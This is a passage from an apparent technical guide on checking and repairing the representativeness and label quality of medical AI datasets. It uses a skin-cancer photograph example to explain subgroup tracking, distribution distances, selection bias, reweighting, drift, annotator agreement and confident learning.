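Before a biopsy, a specialist wants to know whether a lesion is cancer or benign, which is what the archive's labels record. A family doctor has to decide whether a specialist should look at the lesion. Some benign lesions look so much like cancer that referring them is right, but those referrals would count as mistakes if judged against the archive's labels.

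**Cost of errors.** If one missed cancer is as bad as $k$ false alarms, a doctor should act when the probability of cancer is above

$$p = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

This gives a cut-off of 1% for the family doctors and 5% for the specialists, who can still catch a cancer that the model misses. These cut-offs depend on calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration on the archive would carry over to the hospital far better than to the service.

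Real devices can produce many false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* reports that DermaSensor's main trial found a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of only 20.7%. According to the review, this specificity means that roughly 80 of every 100 flagged lesions are benign, but it actually means that the device flags about 79 of every 100 benign lesions. At the same sensitivity and specificity, 77% of flagged lesions would be benign at the hospital and 98% at the family-doctor service.

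The archive will suit the hospital as long as the hospital's camera and referrals stay much the same. It is a poor match for the family doctors from the first day. In either case somebody has to keep checking, and Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained.

The archive is still imperfect for the hospital, which also needs more than 20 cancers to test the model on group C. Although the archive suits the hospital's use best, the hospital may have the least to gain from the model, because AI helped experts far less than generalists in the studies that Sollis and colleagues reviewed. A good fit is therefore not enough reason to build the model. Suitable data for family doctors is scarce. One review of 272 studies found only two with evidence from places where cancer was as uncommon as it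 is in primary care.

### Choosing subgroups and conditions to track

Builders could divide patients in many ways, but each extra division leaves fewer examples in each group. A trait is worth tracking if the model might plausibly do worse for some people because of it, or if mistakes would harm some people more. The FDA's order requires tests across age, body site, skin type and other relevant clinical factors. Conditions of use also matter, since *New Primary and Secondary Prevention Measures for Cutaneous Melanoma* found that tattoos, body folds and poor image quality limited several models.

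A class such as "cancer" may also need to be split into types. In one review covered by Sollis and colleagues, AI sensitivity was 84.2% for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but 60.3% for squamous cell carcinoma, which is more common. An archive with many "cancer" photographs could therefore still have too few of one type. The family-doctor service might record skin tone, age, body site, cancer type and phone model, and note when a tattoo or skin fold obscures the lesion.

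Categories from one country may not suit another. One of Zhao and colleagues' curators pointed out that race does not work the same way in a South Asian country as in the United States. Other curators had to use coarser categories than they wanted because they lacked data or time, and some had to keep the binary gender categories common in medical records. The traits to track also depend on the task. Skin tone is an obvious choice for photographs of skin, but a dataset for transcribing doctors' speech would need to record accent instead.

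### When a trait is missing or off limits

Datasets often have no record of the trait in question. Sollis and colleagues identified 35 public skin-image datasets, and only three explicitly included skin tone. The ISIC archive, a large international collection that appears in 21 of the 37 reviews, has no systematic record of skin tone. Six reviews used country of origin as a substitute.

A substitute can hide the difference builders are looking for. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group C. If half the people the substitute places in group C belong to group A, the measured sensitivity for group C will be 80%, and the gap will appear half as large as it is. Builders can check a substitute on a small sample where they know the real trait. They can also ask trained people to rate skin tone from the photographs, or ask patients to volunteer it for a separate test set.

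The law may also restrict what builders can ask. One of Zhao and colleagues' curators said that some questions about labellers' personal lives might be illegal in a particular country. Where similar limits apply to patients, a builder may be able to record the physical feature that affects the model, such as how light or dark the skin looks in the picture, without asking about race or ethnicity. The builder would still need legal advice, because a measurement of skin can itself reveal something sensitive.

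If none of this works, the statement should name the groups for which nobody has tested the model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) goes further and says that users must restrict a model when its operating conditions are not fully known. The FDA's advisers suggested more flexibility for groups with few cases, including allowing some of the evidence to be collected after the product is on sale. Collecting it can take a long time. At the family-doctor service, only one photograph in a thousand shows a cancer from group C, so the service would need about 139,000 photographs to get 139 that do.

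### Reusing data made for another purpose

The service would be reusing pictures the hospital took to treat its own patients. Reuse saves money and often works, but it requires a new statement of use and a new check of the data. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare models, often move from one research community to another and that this raises the risk of unsuitable uses.

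The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset has 768 records, all from women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over, and one of its eight measurements is the number of pregnancies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) cites the historian Joanna Radin's account of how the dataset entered a public repository for machine learning. *i2b2-ML* (2026) describes it as widely used to build and compare models that predict diabetes, and uses it to test a software module. It hardly matters who the women were if the aim is to check that software runs. But the dataset contains no men and nobody from any other population, so even a perfect score on it would be little evidence that a model can predict diabetes in the general public.

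QUT's *Study raises concerns about AI health-prediction models trained on unreliable datasets* warns that some models that predict stroke and diabetes may be trained on data whose source nobody can verify. A builder who doesn't know where records came from can't tell which population they represent.

Some dataset makers object that they can't be expected to foresee how others will use their data, and the evidence supports them. One creator whom Orr and Crawford interviewed had made a dataset as a by-product of an experiment and never intended it for AI. Another had helped to build YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. Other people later used it as a basis for MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that companies and law enforcement then used. The curators in Zhao and colleagues' study could not find out who was using their datasets, because a citation may refer only to the ideas in the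 accompanying paper.

Hutchinson and colleagues accept that nobody can predict a dataset's future, and conclude that makers should record their assumptions and decisions in detail. A maker who states one use clearly doesn't have to imagine all the others, because anyone with a different use can test the dataset against their own requirements. Unpredictability is also a weaker objection for harms a maker can foresee. A dataset creator in Orr and Crawford's study had a rule for these, to "prevent it if you can, or warn against it if you can't". He had worked on satellite images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur, which his team never released because an armed group might have used them to find targets.

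Warnings about a dataset have less effect once people have copied it. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes how DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two image datasets withdrawn after public concern, stayed online in altered forms. During the pandemic, people added masks to the faces to improve face recognition. Datasets derived from others can also lose the original documentation. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that repositories keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with the reasons for its withdrawal. This would help people who go back to the original source, but those who download an unlabelled copy would still have to find out where it came from.

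## Checking and repairing representativeness

A statement of use describes the people and conditions a model will be used on, so builders can compare a dataset with them. They first have to decide what kind of match they need, because statisticians have argued since the late 19th century about what makes a sample representative.

### What people mean by a representative sample

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers in 1979 and 1980 on how writers used the phrase "representative sample". Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, count nine meanings in the first three papers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use six meanings and add two categories from recent AI research, one for synthetic copies of real data and one for uses with no stated meaning. They then read the papers that introduced new datasets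 at two AI conferences in 2021, NeurIPS and ICCV, and noted every meaning each paper used.

| Meaning of "representative" | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the population's variety | 66 | 27 |
| Absence of selective forces: nothing made some cases likelier to enter than others | 41 | 7 |
| Miniature: the same proportions as the population | 15 | 10 |
| Typical or ideal cases | 14 | 4 |
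| Assertion without support | 10 | 2 |
| Reference to a sampling method, described elsewhere in the paper | 108 | 30 |
| Synthetic copy of real data | 18 | 5 |
| No stated meaning | 2 | 1 |

"Miniature" means the same as "reflection" here. Across both conferences, 93 of the 140 papers used the coverage sense and only 25 used the miniature sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard think a popular documentation template may have encouraged this, because its question about representativeness gives geographic coverage as an example. The figures for selective forces are easy to misread, since in most of those papers the researchers were admitting that such forces had shaped their data. One team, for example, had recruited its participants at its own university. By contrast, one paper described its questions, which were drawn from Wikipedia, as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information"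 and offered no evidence.

"Representative" also has an older political sense, meaning someone who stands for other people. Chasalow and Levy describe how the two senses conflicted in American crop statistics. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours, and nobody expected them to be typical farmers. By the 1920s their estimates had become a problem, so the department began asking each reporter only about his own farm. But the reporters were a poor sample of farmers because of the same qualities that had made them good spokesmen. The department eventually turned to random sampling and gave up its long relationships with the volunteers.

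A dataset can also resemble a population without giving the people in it any influence. Even if photographs of group C were included in exactly the right proportion, those patients would not gain any say in how the family-doctor service uses its model. Chasalow and Levy warn that calling a dataset "representative" gives it scientific and political authority that it may not deserve.

Some statisticians would rather drop the word "representative". Leslie Kish called it "a term easier to avoid", as quoted in *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)*. Rudolph and colleagues have proposed calling a sample representative if its results generalise to a well-defined target population. Builders want results that generalise, but *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects that the definition gives little help in finding out whether they do.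 Builders can be more useful by naming the population and the traits they compared, and by saying whether they meant the dataset to reflect the population or to cover it.

### Finding reference figures

A comparison needs figures for the target population. Kish wanted researchers to define a population by its content, units, extent and time. For the family-doctor service, the content is lesions that doctors choose to photograph, the extent is the service's own practices, and the time is the two years until the first review. The units are harder to define because the archive's 100 photographs from group C might come from 100 patients or from 15 patients with several moles each, and 15 patients would provide much less information about the group.

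Published figures used to check a dataset may describe a slightly different population from the one it is meant to represent. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, checked a collection of medical images that six American sites built during the COVID-19 pandemic. By August 2022 it held images from more than 40,000 patients. They compared all the patients against the 2020 US census, and the COVID-19 patients against national case counts. The first comparison shows how well the collection represents everyone who might become a patient, and the second shows how well its COVID-19 patients represent people who had caught the disease.

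The reference figures were also incomplete, with race missing for more than 30% of the national cases and ethnicity for more than 40%. By ethnicity, the collection looked much closer to the census than to the case counts, and Whitney and colleagues think the missing entries probably explain the difference. A builder who sees a mismatch should therefore check how complete the reference is before paying for new data.

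The family-doctor service could avoid some of this trouble by running a pilot. If its doctors photographed 1,000 lesions in the ordinary way and recorded skin tone, age and phone model, they could estimate group C's 5% share to within about 1.4 percentage points. This check needs only the patients' traits, so they wouldn't have to wait for diagnoses.

### Comparing traits and combinations

The simplest comparison is to divide each group's share of the dataset by its share of the target population. In the archive, the ratio is 1.15 for group A, 0.47 for B and 0.20 for C. Clinical trial researchers use a similar ratio and usually accept anything from 0.8 to 1.2, though Whitney and colleagues call that range somewhat ad hoc. Group A is within the range, while B and C are below it.

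Whitney and colleagues preferred a single figure for each trait, the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $S$ and $T$ are the two sets of shares and $M$ is their average, the distance is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x S(x)\log_2\frac{S(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x T(x)\log_2\frac{T(x)}{M(x)}}$$

The distance runs from 0, when two sets have identical shares, to 1, when they have no category in common. The distance between the archive's skin-tone shares and the service's is only 0.16, even though group C has just a fifth of the share it should have. A summary across groups gives little weight to a small group, so builders also need the ratio for each group.

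Leaving out empty categories can also distort the result. Whitney and colleagues summed only over categories in which both populations had somebody. Suppose the archive had no photographs from group C and 93% from A. The full formula would give a distance of 0.20 between the archive and the service, but leaving out the empty category would give 0.12. An archive that excluded group C entirely would then appear more representative than the real one.

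Matching each trait separately doesn't guarantee that the combinations match. If all 100 photographs from group C showed patients under 40, the archive's overall age distribution could still match the service's, because group C is too small to affect it much. Checking age and skin tone separately would miss the absence of older patients from group C.

Builders can rarely check every combination of traits, because some groups have too few examples. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large image collection, that could handle only one trait at a time for this reason. Builders can limit the check to combinations of the traits they have to track under the statement of use.

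### Comparing whole distributions

Age, image brightness and sharpness don't fall into natural groups, and sorting them into bands throws information away. Several measures compare their whole distributions instead. One of the most common is the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of earth, it measures how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left(\inf_{\pi \in \Gamma(\mu,\nu)} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

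Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions, $\pi$ is a plan for moving the earth, $\Gamma$ is the set of all possible plans, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between points $x$ and $y$. With $p=1$, the result is the average distance moved under the plan that moves the earth least, in the units of the trait. A distance of 0.5 for age means turning one age distribution into the other takes an average shift of half a year.

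An average distance can hide a serious gap. The distance would be 0.5 if every patient in a dataset were half a year too old, which is a trivial fault. It would also be 0.5 if 1% of the patients were 30 when they should have been 80 and the rest matched the target, but that fault could remove most of the oldest patients.

Wasserstein distance can also mislead when the categories have no natural order. If a program numbers groups A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, the archive is 0.16 from the service. Swapping the numbers of B and C raises the distance to 0.20, even though the photographs haven't changed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report a distance of 1.32 for race in one of their census samples. The distance could not exceed 1 if all categories were one unit apart, so the figure probably depends on how the census numbers them.

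Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two examples are. If $x$ and $x'$ are random examples from the dataset, and $y$ and $y'$ are random examples from the target population, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The formula adds the average similarity within each of the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

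The MMD depends on the kernel, which scores how similar two examples are. If the kernel scores 1 for two photographs from the same skin-tone group and 0 otherwise, the archive's squared MMD is 0.0224. Group C contributes only 0.0016 of that, or 7%, although its relative shortage is the worst. Kernels for continuous features usually have a width, which sets how quickly similarity falls as two examples grow further apart. With a very large width, all photographs count as alike, and with a very small one, hardly any two do, so either extreme can bring the MMD close to zero even when the datasets differ.

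Neither distance has a fixed threshold for an acceptable match, and two random samples from the same population will rarely give exactly zero. A builder can find out how much distance chance alone produces by pooling the two sets, splitting the pool at random many times and measuring the distance each time. The distance between the original sets matters only if it is larger than nearly all of these random distances.

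For photographs, the builder also has to choose which features to compare. If those features left out skin tone, both distances could be near zero even for an archive with nobody from group C. Delseny and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of images is representative, though some failures can be detected. They consider mammograms an easier case, because they show one part of the body under controlled conditions and vary mainly with the patient's age, genes, body size and similar traits. Skin photographs from doctors' phones vary in more ways.

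Delseny and colleagues' working group, which included engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, disagreed about whether only the test set has to be representative. Limiting the requirement to the test set would make training data cheaper, but it would also remove one level of checking, and a team might discover a weak training set only at the end of the project. For the skin-lesion model, a sensible compromise would be to require only the test set to be representative but compare both sets with the pilot.

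### Selection that more data does not cure

A larger sample reduces random error, but it may do little about selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how the two combine. For a sample of $n$ from a population of $N$, the difference between the sample's average and the population's is

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho_{R,G} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

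where $G$ is the quantity of interest and $f = n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the sample. The last term, $\sigma_G$, is the standard deviation of $G$, which measures how much it varies from case to case. The first term, $\rho_{R,G}$, is the correlation between $G$ and $R$, which is 1 for cases that entered the sample and 0 for the rest. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps it close to zero, because a case's chance of entering doesn't depend on its value.

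Suppose the family-doctor service photographs 100,000 lesions, 2,000 of them cancerous. It asks doctors to send in some of the pictures, and they are a little more likely to send the worrying ones. Of the 10,000 it receives, 300 show cancer, so the sample's cancer rate is 3% instead of 2%. Here $f$ is 0.1, the middle term is 3, $\sigma_G$ is 0.14, and the correlation is only 0.024. Yet a random sample of just under 200 lesions would typically come as close to the true rate as these 10,000 do.

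If the service collected 50,000 photographs, half the population, with the same correlation, it would still measure 2.33%. That estimate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 1,700. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 2.2% to 2.5% and exclude the true rate, because the standard calculation allows for random error but not for selection. Meng warns that when selection is biased, more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

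His own example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination showed the same effect. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys with official records of first doses. A Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by more than a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 did.

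Trying harder to reach people can make a survey's respondents less representative. Schouten and colleagues describe a Dutch survey from 1998 in which 47.2% of the sample had responded after one month and 59.7% after two. Registers showed that 15.0% of the whole sample had at least one parent born abroad. Among respondents, the figure was 12.9% after the first month and 12.5% after the second, because the extra interviews added too many people like those who had already responded.

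Builders can't calculate the data defect correlation from their sample alone, because it also depends on the cases they didn't collect and, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, a sample contains only cases with $R=1$. But if an outside source gives the true average, builders can put it into Meng's formula and solve for the correlation. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains how the vaccination researchers did this with the official figures.

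Meng's formula is about averages, and he left individual predictions for later work, but the formula applies to test scores because they are averages. A model's sensitivity, for example, is the average of a variable that is 1 for each cancer the model finds and 0 for each one it misses. If obvious cancers are more likely to reach the hospital's archive than subtle ones, a test on the archive will overstate the model's sensitivity among the family doctors' patients, and adding more photographs collected the same way won't correct the error. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies passive data collection in complex social systems, also describes collecting more data as a very inefficient way to fix faults in sampling.

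### Repairing proportions by reweighting

If a dataset contains every relevant group but in the wrong proportions, builders can reweight it. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset.

| Group | Share of the service's patients | Share of the archive | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | 0.87 |
| B | 15% | 7% | 2.14 |
| C | 5% | 1% | 5.00 |

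Suppose the service buys a finished model and tests it on the archive. The model finds 1,656 of the 1,840 cancers in group A (90%), 112 of 140 in B (80%) and 12 of 20 in C (60%). Its overall sensitivity is 89% without weights and 87% with them, because the weights make the groups on which the model does worse count for more. The same weights can be used in training, where an error on a photograph from group C counts as five errors. The weights leave the archive's cancer rate at 20%, so correcting for prevalence is a separate step.

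Unequal weights make the overall result less precise. Kish's formula estimates the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the archive, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 12,671, so the effective sample size is about 7,890. The correction reduces the archive's precision by roughly a fifth, which is a reasonable loss. Kish's formula is an approximation that works best when the results vary by similar amounts in every group.

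The figure of 7,890 doesn't show how well builders can measure the model's performance in a single group. Group C still has only 20 cancers after weighting. If the model missed one more of them, its weighted sensitivity would drop by 0.25 percentage points, nearly six times the effect of another missed cancer in group A. A wrong label in group C has the same exaggerated effect.

Weighting by combinations of several traits soon produces tiny groups with very large weights. A common alternative, called raking, adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time, repeating the cycle until all the traits match. This corrects the totals for each trait but doesn't guarantee that combinations of traits match. Builders can also cap the largest weights, which improves precision but leaves some of the original mismatch.

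Reweighting works only if the cases in each group resemble the cases they should represent. Schouten and colleagues explain this condition with a distinction from research on missing data. Data is "missing at random" if, within known subgroups, people who respond are on average the same as people who don't. Weights based on those subgroups can then repair the sample. If respondents and nonrespondents differ even within the subgroups, the weights cannot fully correct the difference.

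The archive doesn't meet the condition, since weighting can't supply the ordinary moles that never reached the hospital. Its lack of phone pictures is a more basic problem. A phone picture's weight would be 100% divided by zero, which is undefined, and every picture from the hospital's camera would get a weight of zero, so the service has to collect phone pictures. Photographing some lesions with both the hospital camera and a phone would be especially informative, because any difference in the model's answers for the same lesion would come from the picture, not the patient.

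### Data that never reaches the collection

Sometimes a dataset lacks the most important events because the events themselves prevent data collection. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed a product owner who analyses crash data from a fleet of vehicles. The most severe crashes destroy the hardware that collects the data. The team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them, while missing the worst 10%, which by the product owner's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents.

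Ordinary checks would not reveal that crashes that destroy the recorder are missing. The surviving records could be accurate and complete, and match the fleet's vehicles, drivers and roads. Collecting data for another ten years would only add more crashes that the recorder survives. Giving extra weight to the few fatal crashes on record would help only if they resembled the missing ones, but the recorders probably survived because those impacts were different. The team needs a source that doesn't depend on the recorder, such as police reports, examinations of wrecks or crash tests.

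The hospital archive may have a milder gap of the same kind. When a family doctor mistakes a cancer for a harmless mole, the patient doesn't get a referral, and the cancer reaches the hospital late, when it may look different, or not at all. Yet family doctors most need help with these early cancers that look harmless. The service could use cancer registries to trace patients who were diagnosed after a doctor had reassured them. Photographs from the first visit may not exist, but the registries would at least show how many such cases the archive lacks.

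### Drift after release

A dataset that represents the target population today may not do so next year, a change called drift. Patients may grow older, a new phone may process colours differently, or doctors may change which lesions they photograph. Machine learning usually relies on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. The statistician David Hand, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, considers this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

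People can also disagree about whether old data should represent the future. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers but paid only two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers cited the 1870 census and other figures that showed higher death rates among Black Americans, and argued that the difference was permanent. Their opponents replied that past death rates no longer predicted future ones because slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. A new census could have tested the claim about death rates, but it could not have settled whether equal treatment was a right.

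Moving a model to a new place raises a similar problem. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 analysis of American patient data used to train medical models. In 71% of the studies, some patients came from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. A hospital in one of those states would have to test such a model on its own patients, since the published results could not show how well it worked there. In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment, the samples that best reflected California were not the best for predicting incomes in most other states.

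A model can also cause drift. Suppose the family doctors come to rely on their model and start photographing moles they would once have ignored. The cancer rate among the photographs could fall from 2% to 1%. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of warnings that are correct would drop from nearly 16% to about 8%, although the model had not changed.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard accept that nobody can prepare for every future change, and recommend monitoring a model for as long as it is in use. Where the risks are high, they suggest starting in "shadow mode", in which the model processes real cases but nobody acts on its outputs. Whitney and colleagues recalculated their distances each time a new batch of images arrived, which showed, for example, that the share of male patients was rising.

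The family-doctor service could compare each month's photographs with those from its pilot by skin tone, age, phone model and brightness, and track how many lesions the model flags. These checks can give an early warning because they do not need diagnoses, but they cannot show whether the model has started to miss cancers. For that, the service needs to know what happened to patients whose lesions the model did not flag, and it will rarely find out if only flagged patients see a specialist. It could have specialists examine a random sample of unflagged lesions, or check later cancer diagnoses against its records.

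### Signs that a claim of representativeness is empty

Readers can't check a claim that a dataset is representative unless it names a population, and a claim without a date may describe a population that no longer exists. A large dataset doesn't make up for omitting either. George Gallup built the reputation of his opinion polls on this point after the *Literary Digest* magazine wrongly predicted the 1936 American election. He said the magazine failed because it focused on the number of replies instead of how representative they were.

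Developers sometimes check a sample against the dataset it came from instead of the population the model will be used on. Chasalow and Levy note that some algorithms pick out a "representative" subset of a large dataset, meaning one that preserves the dataset's patterns. Developers also call a test set representative when they have split their data at random. A random tenth of the hospital archive would represent the archive very well, but it would represent the family doctors' patients as badly as the full archive does.

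A weighted dataset always matches the target on the traits used to set the weights, so that match is weak evidence that the dataset is representative. After reweighting, the archive's skin-tone groups are at exactly 80%, 15% and 5%, and they would be even if every photograph from group C came from one patient. Traits not used in the weighting, such as age or body site, provide better evidence. If their proportions also move closer to the pilot's figures, the weights have probably corrected more than skin tone. If they move further away, the weights have corrected skin tone but made the dataset less representative on those other traits.

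## Checking and repairing labels

Reweighting magnifies the effect of wrong labels in underrepresented groups, so builders need to find out how many labels are wrong. They also need to identify the types of error, because some do far more damage than others.

### Kinds of error and what they do

Random errors can fall on any example. A clerk who occasionally clicks the wrong box produces them. A model can often learn the right answer anyway, because most similar photographs still have the right label, but this takes plenty of similar photographs, and the archive has only 20 cancers from group C. In a test set, random errors pull scores towards 50% when there are two classes. If a share $e$ of the labels has flipped at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score about

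$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The better model stays ahead on average, but its lead shrinks from five points to four.

Other errors depend on the class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) point out that in ImageNet a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". A model trained on such labels learns the confusion as if it were a rule. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a severe case in the standard dataset for training models to classify scanned documents, which has 400,000 pages in 16 categories. Seven volunteers checked every page over about two years and found that roughly 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the mislabeled "letters" that the team could relabel were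 memos. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole dataset, that model must have reproduced almost nine in ten of the errors in it.

Label errors concentrated in one subgroup may barely change the overall error rate. Suppose the hospital had labelled 4 of the 20 cancers from group C "benign". Only 0.04% of the archive's labels would be wrong, but a fifth of that group's cancers would be mislabelled. A model trained on the archive would learn to classify similar lesions as benign. A test that used the same labels would count correct detections of these cancers as false alarms.

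Competent people can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo (2026) sampled these questions in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that for 19% of them, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, accept that examples with no single best answer may be usable in training, where the differences average out, but consider such examples poor test items because a test treats every label as the truth.

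### How a rare class magnifies a small error

Suppose labelers mark 1% of the benign lesions in the skin photographs as cancer and miss no cancers. The table shows the result for 10,000 photographs from each place.

| | Family-doctor service (2% cancer) | Hospital archive (20% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cancers, all labelled "cancer" | 200 | 2,000 |
| Benign lesions labelled "cancer" | 98 | 80 |
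| Share of all labels that are wrong | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Share of "cancer" labels that are wrong | 33% | 3.8% |

The labeller is equally careful in both places, but at the service a third of the "cancer" labels are wrong because benign lesions are so much more common. A perfect model would appear to find only 67% of the cancers when tested on the service's labels, compared with 96% on the archive's.

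The effect on training could be worse. A calibrated model trained on the service's photographs would predict how often a lesion gets the label "cancer". For a lesion whose true probability of cancer is $p$, that is

$$p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.99p$$

which can't fall below 1%. The family doctors' cut-off for a referral is also 1%, so they would refer practically everybody. A labelling error that sounds negligible would have made the model useless for its purpose.

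### Auditing a sample

An audit starts with written criteria for each label. RVL-CDIP had no published criteria, so Larson and Leach wrote some and revised them whenever the volunteers met a case the criteria didn't settle. The archive's auditors would have to decide whether "cancer" means a laboratory result or a specialist's opinion.

The auditors should then draw a separate random sample for each label. A single random sample of 300 photographs from the service would include only about six cancers. With the errors above, the archive has 2,080 photographs labelled "cancer" and 7,920 labelled "benign", so the auditors could take 300 of each.

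The people who relabel the sample should not see the old labels or each other's answers. Similarly, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, experienced engineers judged each task before reading an automated check's conclusions. Auditors also make mistakes, so it helps to mix in some examples with known errors to see how many they miss. Guo had one person relabel part of an image benchmark, who judged 41% of the labels wrong but missed 4 of 14 known errors. Correcting for the missed errors raised the estimate to 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90% because there were only 14 known errors.

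**Measuring agreement.** If two people label each photograph, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, especially if nearly every answer is "benign". Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person assigned the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

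Kappa is hard to interpret when a class is rare. Suppose two doctors each recognise 90% of cancers and 98% of benign lesions, and their errors are independent.

| | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service (2% cancer) | 95.8% | 92.8% | 0.42 |
| Archive (20% cancer) | 93.3% | 68.5% | 0.79 |

The doctors are just as skilled at the service as at the archive, and they agree more often there, but their kappa is much lower. The low kappa reflects weaker agreement on cancer diagnoses. When one doctor says "cancer", the other agrees only 44% of the time at the service, compared with 83% at the archive. But kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the doctors, so a builder shouldn't compare kappas from datasets with different prevalence, or reject labels because kappa falls below a conventional threshold. Reporting agreement separately for each class is clearer.

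High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. Two people who learnt the same mistaken rule can agree perfectly. Larson and Leach's volunteers reached 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. That score measures how consistently they applied the new criteria, not whether the criteria were good.

**Estimating the error rate.** Suppose the auditors find that 12 of the 300 "cancer" labels are wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Suppose they find no errors among the 300 "benign" labels. The true rate could still be above zero, and the 95% upper bound is

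$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 1.0% for $n = 300$. One per cent of 7,920 is 79 missed cancers, so the clean result is less reassuring than it looks.

This calculation assumes that the examples are independent. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems, reports an expert audit of 209 of them that found no errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.4%, but many problems came from the same template and could share a mistake. Counting each of the 149 templates once raised the bound to 2.0%. A dataset with several photographs of one patient's moles would need the same adjustment.

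A confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error. Before checking every page of RVL-CDIP, Larson and his co-workers had estimated its error rate from 16,000 pages. The full check of the training set gave a rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on what counted as an error, and sampling error explained only about 0.4 points of the difference. Larson and Leach suspect that people notice some faults only after reading many documents. For example, the volunteers noticed that press releases were split between two categories only after reviewing much of both.

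### Confident learning

A sample shows roughly how many labels are wrong but leaves most of the wrong ones in place. Confident learning is a method of searching the whole dataset for them. *Confident Learning*, by the same three researchers who gave the leopard example, built it from existing ideas about counting, removing and ranking suspect examples. It needs only a model that outputs probabilities, as MIT's *Label Errors* lecture emphasises. On the archive, it would work like this:

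1. Divide the photographs into five parts. Train a model on four parts and use it to predict the fifth, then rotate, so that no prediction comes from a model that has already seen the photograph's label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models gave it across all photographs with that label. This average is the threshold for the class. Suppose it is 0.80 for cancer and 0.93 for benign.
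3. Count a photograph as confidently belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. Leave out photographs that reach neither threshold.
4. Compare these confident predictions with the labels.

| Label in the archive | Confidently cancer | Confidently benign | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer" (2,080) | 1,500 | 60 | 520 |
| "Benign" (7,920) | 10 | 6,590 | 1,320 |

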